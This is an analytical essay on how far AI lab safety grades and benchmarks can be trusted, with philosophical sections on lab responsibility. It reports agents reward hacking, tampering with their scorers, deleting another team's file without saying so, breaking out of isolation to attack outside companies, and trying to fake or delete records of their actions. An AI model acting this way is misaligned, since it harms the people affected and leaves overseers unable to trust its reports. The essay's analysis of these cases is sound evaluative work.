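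IBM came first for transparency in 2025 with 95 points, well ahead of every frontier lab, and xAI tied for last with 14. IBM isn't in the Future of Life Institute's index, because it doesn't build frontier models. A high transparency score doesn't mean that a model is safe. A company could earn points for disclosing that it had trained a model on stolen medical records and never tested it.

### A test of how models behave

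The security company Gray Swan tests the models themselves. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures reward hacking, which means cheating on a task while appearing to complete it. Gray Swan puts each model in 25 scenarios and records how often it cheats.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Other agents tampered with the program that scored their work.

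The table compares these results with the index.

| | Safety index score, July 2026 | Cheating by a leading model | Cheating by another of its models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) | 14.1% (Claude Opus 5) |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 1.1% (GPT-6.2 Sol) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI | 0.65 | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | – |

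Anthropic leads the index while OpenAI's model cheated least, and both results can be right. The index uses evidence up to early June, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. The index also gives little weight to how models behave. Four of its 37 indicators are sets of safety benchmarks, all in the current harms domain. If reviewers weighted the nine indicators in that domain equally, those four would make up about 7% of the overall score (4/9 × 1/6).

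A lab could train a model that almost never cheats and still let its chief executive overrule the safety team, which is roughly what the reviewers criticized at OpenAI. Gray Swan's test is more useful for choosing an agent to manage a company's files, while a lab's governance is a better guide to what it will do when a bad test result threatens a launch. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* makes a similar distinction, calling the index more useful for judging suppliers than for ranking products.

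The lead over Anthropic is also uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 scored the same as Fable 5.2, and Faisal reports that its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. Models from the same company often differ by more than the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a customer can learn little about a particular model from one grade for the whole company.

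The ranking also changes with the type of behavior tested. Google's newest models were among the strongest on a test of whether hidden instructions in a web page or document can hijack an agent. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI instead measured how much it would cost an attacker to make four leading models help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

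Whether a model has cheated can depend on how its task was worded. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026), OpenAI's Astra had to show its "ability" at chess and used a chess program in all 20 games. When Hoang added a definition that required the model to rely on its own reasoning, it used the program in none of five games. Some apparent dishonesty may be a reasonable reading of vague instructions, although Astra never mentioned in its final answers that it had used the program.

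An agent that rarely cheats when tested alone may cheat more often when it works with others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Labs increasingly use agents in large teams, so testing agents alone could make a model look much safer than it is in use.

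Gray Swan also has possible conflicts of interest. It sells private tests to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones under a written policy. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and has chaired the board's safety committee. None of this shows that Gray Swan favored OpenAI, and it publishes its results for every model. But it keeps the test questions private so that labs can't train on them, which makes the results harder for others to check.

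### How far to trust the index

The AI Safety Index's biggest weakness is that reviewers mostly see what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are true. For example, it doesn't grade how much labs spend on protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose this. A lab with excellent security could get a worse grade than a lab with average security that publishes a longer policy.

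Reviewers sometimes look beyond the documents. They compared companies' whistleblowing policies with how the companies had treated whistleblowers, and found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba didn't match their policies. They could do this because employees had spoken out or gone to court. Reviewers can't make the same comparison when a lab shortens a safety test without disclosing it.

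Companies also affect their grades by deciding whether to answer the survey. Answering it is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, and the answers can fill gaps in other domains. xAI had taken part before but didn't this time, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. Some of that fall could reflect missing information instead of worse safety work, although the Grok images were a serious failure whether or not xAI answered the survey.

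The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers agreed. An average of C could come from two reviewers who both gave a C, or from one who gave a B+ and one who gave a D-, in which case neither thought the lab deserved a C. Publishing the range of grades in each domain, without reviewers' names, would show how far apart the reviewers were.

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI probably doesn't depend on one reviewer. If five reviewers graded every domain and one of them always graded Anthropic a full letter too high, its overall score would rise by 0.2, which is less than its lead of 0.38.

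### Graders with a cause

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for strict limits on AI. In its December 2025 press release for the previous edition, its president, Max Tegmark, said US AI companies were "less regulated than restaurants" (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). Axios notes that Russell and two other reviewers, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, share the institute's serious concerns about advanced AI. A fourth reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, the advocacy group whose strategy chief challenged Amodei in October.

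One indicator is especially hard to defend. It gives companies credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement that calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. The institute itself promotes that statement. A lab could reject the ban because it prefers another policy, and we would learn little from that about how carefully it tests its models.

The effect on the total is small, however. If all indicators in a domain had equal weight, moving from an F to an A on this one would raise a company's overall score by only 0.07. Bias is more likely to affect how harsh the grades are. A reviewer who thinks it is too early to build superintelligence may give every company's plan for controlling it an F, while a less worried reviewer might give the same plans a C, even though both could agree on which plan is best. An F partly reflects the reviewer's opinion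 about how much safety work is enough, so the companies' ranking is more trustworthy than their letter grades.

Expertise and strong opinions are also hard to separate here. People who have spent years studying how AI could cause a catastrophe are likely to worry about it, and a panel without them would know less. A good check would be to give the same evidence to experts with different views and see whether the ranking changed.

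### When labs study for the test

The institute wants its grades to change how companies behave. Its website lists ways for each company to raise its score "with relatively modest effort", and Tegmark told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies. If a lab publishes a whistleblowing policy to get a better grade, its employees still get the policy.

Grades may lead labs to improve what reviewers can see and neglect the rest. Suppose a lab has $1 million to spend. It could write a more detailed framework, which might raise its grade from a C to a B, or look for faults in the system that monitors its internal agents, work no reviewer would notice. A lab that cares about its reputation would choose the framework even if the monitoring work prevented far more harm. Customers create the same problem because they also reward only the safety they can see.

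The index's current harms domain includes standard safety tests. Research on safetywashing has found that scores on many such tests rise as models become more capable, so a higher score may partly reflect general capability. One of the index's reviewers dismissed passing these tests as "basic functionality".

### Labs that report more can look worse

*OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic faced questions about agents that had hacked outside companies from supposedly secure internal systems. These two companies rank highest on the safety index. Other labs reported nothing comparable, but that does not show they were safer.

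But the number of incidents a lab reports is

reported incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share disclosed.

Suppose lab A has 20 incidents, detects 80% of them and discloses every one it finds, so it reports 16. Lab B has 40 incidents, detects 20% and discloses half of those, so it reports 4. Lab B had twice as many incidents but looks four times safer. If customers and reviewers punish lab A for its 16 reports, they give it a reason to monitor its agents less closely.

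In the index, reporting serious incidents can raise a company's grade for information sharing, while the incidents themselves can lower its grade for current harms. Grading these separately is sensible, but the two effects don't necessarily cancel out. The July attack came after the cutoff, so it hasn't affected any grade yet.

OpenAI also didn't disclose the attack entirely by choice. According to Faisal, Hugging Face revealed it on July 16, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later. When OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian Medicare portal in June, the company didn't tell the government until September. A lab deserves more credit for reporting something that nobody else would have found.

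The quality of a disclosure matters too. On August 26, OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), with a technical report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out the same day. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Agents also looked for ways to fake or delete records of their actions.

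*OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticizes OpenAI's report for quoting almost none of the agents' reasoning, whereas METR's report did quote it. OpenAI made METR's report possible by giving METR's investigators six days on OpenAI's premises, and later more data than it had first planned to provide. But OpenAI decided which dates they could examine, and earlier incidents during training were out of scope. METR took no payment, although it accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models.

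Grades would be fairer if they relied more on incidents that labs can't hide. In August, a British government evaluation found that agents using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took unauthorized actions online (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*). Neither company could keep that result out of the public record by staying silent. But a lab could avoid such bad publicity by never letting outsiders test its models, so graders should treat a refusal to allow outside testing as a bad sign.

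Labs could also be graded on reports from users. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 complaints about misbehaving agents, 121 of them severe. Nobody has verified them, and they come mostly from sites popular with programmers. A product with more users will also attract more complaints even if it is equally safe.

### Do better grades mean fewer incidents?

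Nobody appears to have shown that labs with better safety grades later have fewer incidents, and the available figures aren't good enough to test this well. Stanford HAI reports that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. But the database's editors rely heavily on English-language news, and well-known companies get more coverage.

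A fair test would count only incidents that happen after the grades are set, because past incidents already lower a company's grade. Researchers would also have to adjust for how much people use each company's models. Rose could divide airline accidents by the number of flights, but labs don't routinely publish comparable figures for their agents.

There are very few companies to compare. Even meaningless grades would put the top three labs in the right order by chance one time in six. Researchers would need several years of results, or a comparison of many separate models, to be confident that the grades worked. Disasters are so rare that researchers would have to study smaller failures and hope that the same precautions prevent both.

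The Gray Swan results are slightly encouraging. The leading models from the four labs in the table rank in the same order on the cheating test as their companies do in July's index, except that OpenAI and Anthropic swap places. But cheating in a test isn't an incident, and the best explanation may be that the labs with the most money and skilled researchers do well on both the test and the index.

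## What standard is it fair to hold a lab to?

Anthropic's C+ is the best grade in the AI Safety Index, and also a worrying grade for a company that says its technology could cause a catastrophe. People who argue about a lab often agree on what it did but compare it with different things. Four standards are common:

- The rivals standard compares a lab with other labs.
- The promise standard compares it with what it said it would do.
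- The danger standard compares it with the care that the risk calls for.
- The absence standard compares the world as it is with the world as it would have been if the lab had never existed.

### One lab, four verdicts

Suppose a lab called Ashdown has two rivals. Each rival's models have a 5% chance of causing a disaster this year, while Ashdown's have a 2% chance. Ashdown promised to stay below 1%, and a well-informed public would accept at most 0.1%.

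| Standard | Comparison for Ashdown's 2% | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals | 5% at each rival | Much safer |
| Promise | Below 1% | Broke its word |
| Danger | At most 0.1% | At least 20 times too risky |
| Absence | The rivals' risk if Ashdown had never existed | Depends on a guess |

With Ashdown, the three labs' risks add up to about 12%. If its two rivals would have run the same 5% risks without it, the total would have been about 10%, and Ashdown has made the world more dangerous. But if they copied one of its safeguards and would otherwise have run risks of 7% each, the total would have been about 14%, and Ashdown has made the world safer. Ashdown has to lower each rival's risk by at least one percentage point to offset the 2% it adds, and nobody can observe whether it did.

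The rivals standard requires only what other labs have shown to be possible, so a lab can't easily call it unrealistic. But if the whole industry is careless, every lab meets it. A US court faced this problem in 1932. Two tugboats had lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey in 1928 because their crews had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Most tugs didn't carry a radio, but Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owners liable anyway, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

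The promise standard protects people who relied on what a lab said, such as an engineer who took a job there because it had promised to pause. But if Ashdown had promised only to stay below 3%, it would have kept its promise with the same models.

The danger standard matters most to the public, but people disagree about which dangers count. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says Anthropic's policy has always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from current AI, such as ordinary chatbot errors. A lab may also be unable to meet the danger standard. For instance, RAND thought nobody could yet build security good enough to stop the best-equipped states. That is a good excuse for a lab's security team but a weaker one for its directors, who could decide not to build a model that needs such security.

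The absence standard is the natural one for someone deciding whether to found a lab or work at one. It is also the easiest to skew in a lab's favor, because the lab's staff can always imagine a more reckless company in its place.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself even though the company warns that such AI could escape human control. They also accuse it of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for rules that suited it. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

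*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week. They include the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, three Fields Medal-winning mathematicians and a former prime minister of Nepal. Leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, said that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything" (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

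The signatories are so varied that the statement is unlikely to be just one faction's grudge. But they could agree partly because the statement doesn't specify what Anthropic should do instead. PauseAI would presumably like the company to stop, and Verdon would not. A Fields Medal doesn't give a signatory inside knowledge of a lab's safeguards. A few signatories also have ties to competitors. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Hendrycks has advised xAI on safety.

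The charge about pledges is largely accurate, since Anthropic did drop its promise to pause. "Quietly" is less fair, because the company published the new policy with its reasons. The word better fits the 2025 change to its security standard, which came eight days before a launch.

The charge about lobbying rests mainly on the draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft allowed a model to be blocked only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and only the Commerce Department could act. The journalist Shakeel Hashim judged the draft weaker than the FRONTIER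 Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July.

These limits would have suited every other lab as well as Anthropic, and the thresholds for harm mirror those in California's laws. Anthropic's Anthony Cimino said the draft left out some of what the company ultimately wants. Mowshowitz replied that people understand a circulated bill as a request, not as a company's ideal law, and that this one showed Anthropic would accept a bad compromise. That seems right, and it is a good reason to distrust Anthropic's lobbying, but it is much weaker evidence about how safe its models are.

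Anthropic defends itself mostly by the rivals and absence standards. When a researcher resigned over safety in September, the company said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Ten days after the statement, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quoted a spokesperson who said the company had tried to start a race to the top and "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". Neither comment replied directly to the statement.

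The signatories rely on the promise and danger standards, so both sides could be right, just as Ashdown is both safer than its rivals and far too risky. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre lead the Future of Life Institute, whose index ranks Anthropic first. They both signed the statement, which is consistent with that ranking because the best lab may still not be good enough.

### Why single out the lab with the best grades?

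An obvious objection to the statement is that it attacks Anthropic, the company with the best grades, and leaves out xAI, which got an F. The signatories answer this in the preamble. They acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but write that Anthropic "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company".

This is a good reason to accuse only Anthropic of hypocrisy, but not to call only Anthropic unsafe, because every frontier lab would be unsafe by the danger standard. Someone who reads that one company is "not a safe AI company" may well assume the others are safer. The signatories could have avoided giving that impression by adding a sentence about the other labs to the statement itself.

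Some critics think Anthropic is the most dangerous lab. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider it "the most likely company to get everyone killed". This could be true even if Anthropic is also the most careful. Suppose Ashdown's models are so advanced that, without precautions, they would be four times as dangerous as either rival's. If Ashdown's precautions halve that danger and its rivals take none, Ashdown is still twice as dangerous as either rival. Grades that mostly measure precautions can fail to reflect this remaining danger.

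Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, signed the statement and a day later published his own criticism, *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He judges Anthropic by its leaders' own beliefs. This standard avoids much of the argument about how dangerous AI is, because a lab can hardly object when a critic uses its own estimate. But it is harshest on people who admit the danger. A chief executive who sincerely thought the risk was zero would pass Soares's test without taking any precautions, even though that executive could be the most dangerous of all.

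### Judging effort or results

Suppose two labs, Birch and Cedar, run the same tests, use the same safeguards and have the same 2% chance of a serious accident this year. Birch's agents then shut down a hospital's computers, while Cedar has no accidents. Most people would blame Birch far more, although both labs were equally careful.

Philosophers call this problem moral luck. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel introduced it in a pair of 1976 papers, both titled *Moral Luck*. Nagel starts from the idea that we shouldn't judge people for things they can't control. Yet we blame a driver who has neglected his brakes much more if a child runs into the road than if the road stays empty. Nagel thought neither attitude was a simple mistake, and he didn't claim to know how to reconcile them.

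Williams imagined a painter, based loosely on Paul Gauguin, who leaves his family to paint in Tahiti. The painter can't know in advance whether he will produce great art. Williams argued that only success could justify the choice to the painter himself, and that even success might not justify it to his family. The founders of a frontier lab make a similar bet. If AI turns out well, they may feel they were right to take the risk, but people who never agreed to it could still object.

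Looking at results is also practical, because outsiders can rarely see how careful a lab has been. Suppose a careful lab has a 2% chance of an accident each year, a careless one has a 10% chance, and you think a lab is equally likely to be either. If it has an accident that year, the probability that it is careless rises to 83%. If it doesn't, the probability falls only to 48%. So an accident should change your opinion of a lab much more than a year without one.

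Once investigators know exactly what precautions a lab took, the accident is no further evidence of how careful it was. To judge OpenAI's effort before its agents attacked Hugging Face, for example, we would need to know what its staff had seen in earlier tests and how they responded. METR couldn't settle this because its investigation didn't cover earlier incidents during training. Another lab with equally weak barriers would deserve the same criticism for its precautions even if its agents never tried to get out.

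Birch still owes the hospital more than Cedar does. Williams thought a driver who kills a child through no fault of his own should feel something different from what a bystander feels, and we would think less of him if he didn't. Similarly, we would expect Birch to help repair the damage even if it could prove it had been careful.

Nagel pointed out that people can be lucky in the choices they face, too. A lab that nobody has pressed to remove a safeguard hasn't shown that it would refuse. Google can pay for AI research out of its other businesses, so it might keep a promise that a lab short of money would break, without being any more principled.

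### Does safety that pays deserve credit?

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, even a child who wouldn't notice a higher one. He does it because a reputation for honesty is good for trade. Kant concludes that the shopkeeper's honesty has no moral worth, even though the child gets a fair price, because he acts from self-interest rather than duty.

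We can credit a lab's conduct separately from its motive. A lab that trains its coding assistant to check before deleting files deserves credit for conduct, because this protects its customers' files. If it did so only to sell more subscriptions, it deserves no credit for motive. Credit for conduct should depend on how much the safeguard helps people, so a profitable safeguard that prevents many injuries can deserve more credit than a costly one that prevents few.

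Most real cases are harder than Kant's because a lab can have both motives. One test is whether the lab would have acted the same way if safety hadn't been profitable. If so, the profit shouldn't count against it. A doctor who would treat patients for half her salary doesn't become selfish by accepting the full amount. It is also unclear whose motive matters at a company with more than 5,000 employees. The engineer who proposed a safeguard may have wanted to prevent deaths, while the executive who approved it wanted to avoid a lawsuit.

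If Anthropic's strategy of making labs compete on safety succeeds, its rivals will behave better because it is good for business, like Kant's shopkeeper, rather than because it is right. Anthropic could reasonably reply that the public needs safer models more than it needs companies with pure motives. But by that reasoning, Anthropic's own good intentions can't make up for a weak safeguard or a bad bill.

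Several of the statement's charges are also about motive, including the charge of "self-serving" lobbying. Anthropic may well have hoped to gain from its draft bill, but a company's motives don't determine whether its bill would protect the public. Critics have a stronger case when they point to particular clauses, such as the one that would let outside evaluators certify themselves.

### An optional job that a lab does by halves

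A defender of frontier labs might think that any safety work a lab does is a bonus, since its founders could have chosen not to start a lab or do any safety work.

A puzzle in the philosopher Joe Horton's *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017) shows what is wrong with this argument. A building is about to collapse on two children. You can save one or both, but either way the rubble will crush your arms. You are allowed to save neither, because you aren't morally required to make such a large sacrifice. But it would be wrong to save only one, since saving the other wouldn't injure you any further. So it can be wrong to do only part of something that you were free not to do at all.

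If saving neither is allowed and saving one is wrong, it seems that someone who won't save both ought to save neither. But then a child dies so that the rescuer can avoid doing wrong, which is absurd. Horton's solution is that the sacrifice excuses you only if you are unwilling to make it. If you are willing to lose your arms for one child, you can't use that loss as an excuse for leaving the other, so you ought to save both.

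It is fair to expect extra safety work from a lab when that work adds almost nothing to its costs. For example, a lab that has already decided to hold back a model for four months can't use the cost of the delay as an excuse for not letting outsiders test the model during that time. A lab that has finished its safety tests has a similarly weak excuse for not publishing the results.

The comparison fails for precautions that require a larger sacrifice. Saving the second child requires no extra sacrifice, but another two months of testing might cost a lab billions of dollars or make it lose its place at the frontier, and Horton's argument doesn't show that the lab must accept such a loss. Soares goes much further. He isn't sure whether it can be moral to build a dangerous technology because you would do it more safely than others, but he thinks that anyone who takes on the job must do "everything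 in your power" to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary.

A more basic difference is that Horton's rescuer doesn't put anyone in danger, whereas a lab might. Saving one child is clearly better than saving neither, but a half-careful lab may be worse than no lab. In Gan's model, even an extremely careful third lab may be worse than no third lab. If a lab adds to the danger overall, staying out is better than running it half-carefully, so the puzzle doesn't arise. Its founders had a duty not to endanger people, and can't treat safety work as an act of generosity.

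Under common law, a stranger generally has no duty to rescue a drowning swimmer, but someone who starts a rescue may be liable for leaving the swimmer worse off, partly because other people may have stopped trying to help. Similarly, if a lab presents itself as the safe one, researchers may join it instead of working elsewhere, and politicians may feel less need to write strict rules. The lab then owes the public more care than if it had never made the claim, even if its models are no more dangerous than other labs' models.

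### What praise and blame do to labs

Criticism can change a lab's behavior quickly. After users objected to the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would visibly send flagged requests to another model, Opus 4.8, starting that week. The company kept the restriction. In October, within days of its draft bill leaking, Anthropic admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite part of the bill, Stanciuc reports. In both cases, critics objected to something specific that Anthropic could fix.

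Harsh criticism of the best lab could also lead other labs to say less. Much of the case against Anthropic comes from its own warnings, published policies and statements to investors. A rival's lawyers might conclude that it is safer not to publish anything critics could later quote.

Suppose a public safety promise earns a lab 10 points of goodwill, breaking it loses the lab 40, and the lab sees a 30% chance that it will have to break it. On average the promise loses the lab 2 points (10 − 0.3 × 40), so a lab that cares only about its reputation won't make it. Critics could change this by taking 5 points from every lab that promises nothing. Making the promise would then be the better choice, because the lab would lose 2 points on average instead of 5, and breaking it would still lose the lab 40. Critics could also go easier on broken promises, but then promises would mean less.

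Praising labs too easily creates the opposite problem. If journalists and customers call a lab safe because it has published a framework, every lab will publish one, and the label will no longer distinguish careful labs from careless ones. Khlaaf argued in early 2026 that Anthropic had used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI makes a similar point about the evaluators in Anthropic's draft bill. According to Stanciuc, he said the lack of licensing would lead them to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

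Praise for a particular action is harder to misuse than general praise. Customers and rivals can check whether a lab delayed a model for four months while it built better safeguards, but they can't easily check a claim that a company is responsible. Specific praise also leaves room for criticism, because someone who admires Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms can still oppose its bill.

Blame can also change where people work. If the statement persuades a safety researcher to leave Anthropic for an outside evaluator, the public may gain a more independent check on every lab. If she goes to a rival with weaker safeguards, she might do more good there or find that nobody listens to her.

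## Does it excuse a lab that a rival would do the same?

Labs often answer critics by saying that if they didn't build powerful AI, someone less careful would. Sam Altman made an early version of this argument in May 2015, before OpenAI existed, in an email to Elon Musk that came out in Musk's later lawsuit. Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Musk gave a similar reason for his own company in 2025, saying that AI was coming whether or not he worked on it and that he would rather take part than watch.

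In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that not building the technology either denies people its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Amodei also says the idea behind Anthropic was that a careful company could make the overall risk lower than it would be without that company.

The replacement argument, as we can call it, has two premises and a conclusion:

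1. Other people will build powerful AI whatever this lab does.
2. The world is safer if a careful lab builds it too, or builds it first.
3. So a careful lab may build it, and perhaps even ought to.

Amodei relies on both the replacement argument and his belief that AI can be built safely, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. A lab that accepted only the replacement argument would carry on even then, as long as its rivals were worse.

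### George and the weapons laboratory

Bernard Williams discussed a similar choice in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George is a chemist with poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague points out that if he refuses, the research will go on and the post will go to a keener chemist who will push the work along faster.

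A utilitarian, who judges actions only by their results, would tell George to take the job because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive more slowly. Williams objected that this treats George's deepest convictions as something to drop whenever another person's plans make them inconvenient. He thought each of us is "specially responsible for what he does", more than for what we fail to stop others from doing.

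This objection is weaker against Amodei than against a reluctant recruit, because Amodei hopes AI will cure diseases and so isn't betraying his convictions by building it. Some of the labs' safety researchers are in a position closer to George's. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that many of them feel they must either stop and let less conscientious people replace them, or continue and risk taking part in enormous harm. Benton found a third option and is joining METR, which checks labs from outside.

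George also fills a job that already exists, so the laboratory has the same number of chemists whatever he decides, while someone who founds a new AI lab adds a competitor. George does good by working slowly, but a frontier lab that wants to influence its rivals has to keep up with them.

### Small shares of a large harm

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover separated the excuse that my part is too small to matter from the excuse that someone else will do it if I don't.

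Glover challenged the claim that a small part in a harm is excusable by imagining 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl of 100 beans. The next week the bandits feel guilty, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager would notice the difference any one bandit makes, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm, even if that share is too small for any victim to feel. Similarly, a lab can't excuse a dangerous release just by showing that it adds only slightly to a risk that many labs create together.

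The example of the bandits and the beans doesn't refute the claim that someone else will do it, because if one bandit stays at home and another takes his place, the villagers lose just as much food. Glover accepted that this claim can sometimes be a good argument, but warned that people who use it tend to ignore side effects. Refusing may encourage others to refuse, and taking part may make it easier for others to join in. He contrasted this reasoning with a principle he named after the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said that lies might come to rule the world, but not through him.

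Anthropic followed something like Solzhenitsyn's principle when it refused the Pentagon's terms. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks hours after the government cut its use of Claude. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement left a lot of room for military use, including surveillance of Americans.

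A rival did step in almost immediately, but most people who admire the refusal don't think this made it pointless. Anthropic therefore can't justify building frontier AI solely on the grounds that a rival would do it anyway. It could reply that the cases differ because a careful developer can make a frontier model safer, while mass surveillance is no more acceptable when a careful company supplies it.

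In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, yet it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference by itself. By this reasoning, if three labs each build a system that would cause the same catastrophe, each can be guilty even though the other two would have caused it anyway.

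This criticism applies to labs that do much the same as their rivals and point to one another as an excuse, not to a lab that makes a catastrophe less likely.

Another of Parfit's examples shows a limit on the credit a lab can claim. Four people can save 100 trapped miners by standing on a platform that works a lift. You could be the fourth, or you could save ten other people by yourself while a fifth rescuer takes your place on the platform. You should clearly save the ten. Joining the platform would make you one of four people who saved 100 miners, but the miners would have survived without you.

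If rivals would build powerful AI anyway, they would also bring most of its benefits. A lab that defends itself with this argument can take credit only for the difference it makes, such as a safer model or an earlier cure, and not for every disease AI cures. The two halves of Amodei's sentence also apply in different situations. People lose the benefits if nobody builds the technology, while authoritarian governments get ahead only if somebody does.

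### Does staying out change nothing?

To use this excuse, a lab needs to be fairly sure that someone would replace it. Suppose a careful lab's system would have a 4% chance of causing a disaster and a careless rival's a 6% chance. If the careful lab stays out, the rival builds the system with probability *q*, so the risk is 6% × *q*. Building is therefore safer only if *q* is above two-thirds.

Even if a rival would certainly build the system anyway, whether that excuses a lab can depend on how much the lab speeds up development. Suppose a careful lab builds a system with a 4% risk. Without that lab, a rival would take a year longer to build its own, and safety researchers could use the year to cut the risk of the rival's system from 6% to 3%. The careful lab would then make the world more dangerous by building.

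Some former employees think Anthropic has sped up the race. Zarkesh (2026), who joined the company in October 2024 and led an internal research infrastructure team, describes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* leaving partly out of doubt that Anthropic's existence made the world better off. The letter says that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capability research at all, later planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable.

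Zarkesh says Anthropic sped up its competitors by pushing the frontier forward, by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI, and by helping Chinese developers through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Zarkesh doesn't estimate how much time was lost as a result. But Amodei agrees that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and considers this a real tension in Anthropic's strategy. Gan's model also suggests that rivals slow down somewhat when one lab holds back.

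The claim that a careful lab is better than a careless one has a different weakness, because every lab can believe it is the careful one. Altman and Musk helped start OpenAI because they didn't trust Google. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted a more careful company. Musk started xAI in 2023, saying he wanted a safer alternative to the existing labs. Each founder could say that AI was coming anyway, but acting on that belief added three competitors to the race.

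Zarkesh thinks the argument also distorts how Anthropic sees its rivals. Anthropic would find it harder to justify its own speed if it came to believe that OpenAI was nearly as responsible, so it has an incentive to keep thinking badly of OpenAI. Its opinion may still be right, but it should look for evidence from people with no stake in the answer.

### Pressure as an excuse

To justify an action is to argue that it was right in the circumstances, while to excuse it is to admit that it was wrong but argue that the person deserves less blame, or none. The replacement argument is a justification, but a lab that says competition left it no choice is offering an excuse. Even if we accept that excuse, we can still want someone to stop the lab.

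The best-known excuse of this kind is duress. Under the Model Penal Code, which has shaped the criminal law of many US states, defendants can claim duress only if someone used or threatened unlawful force that a person of reasonable firmness couldn't have resisted. Defendants who recklessly got into the situation generally can't use the defense.

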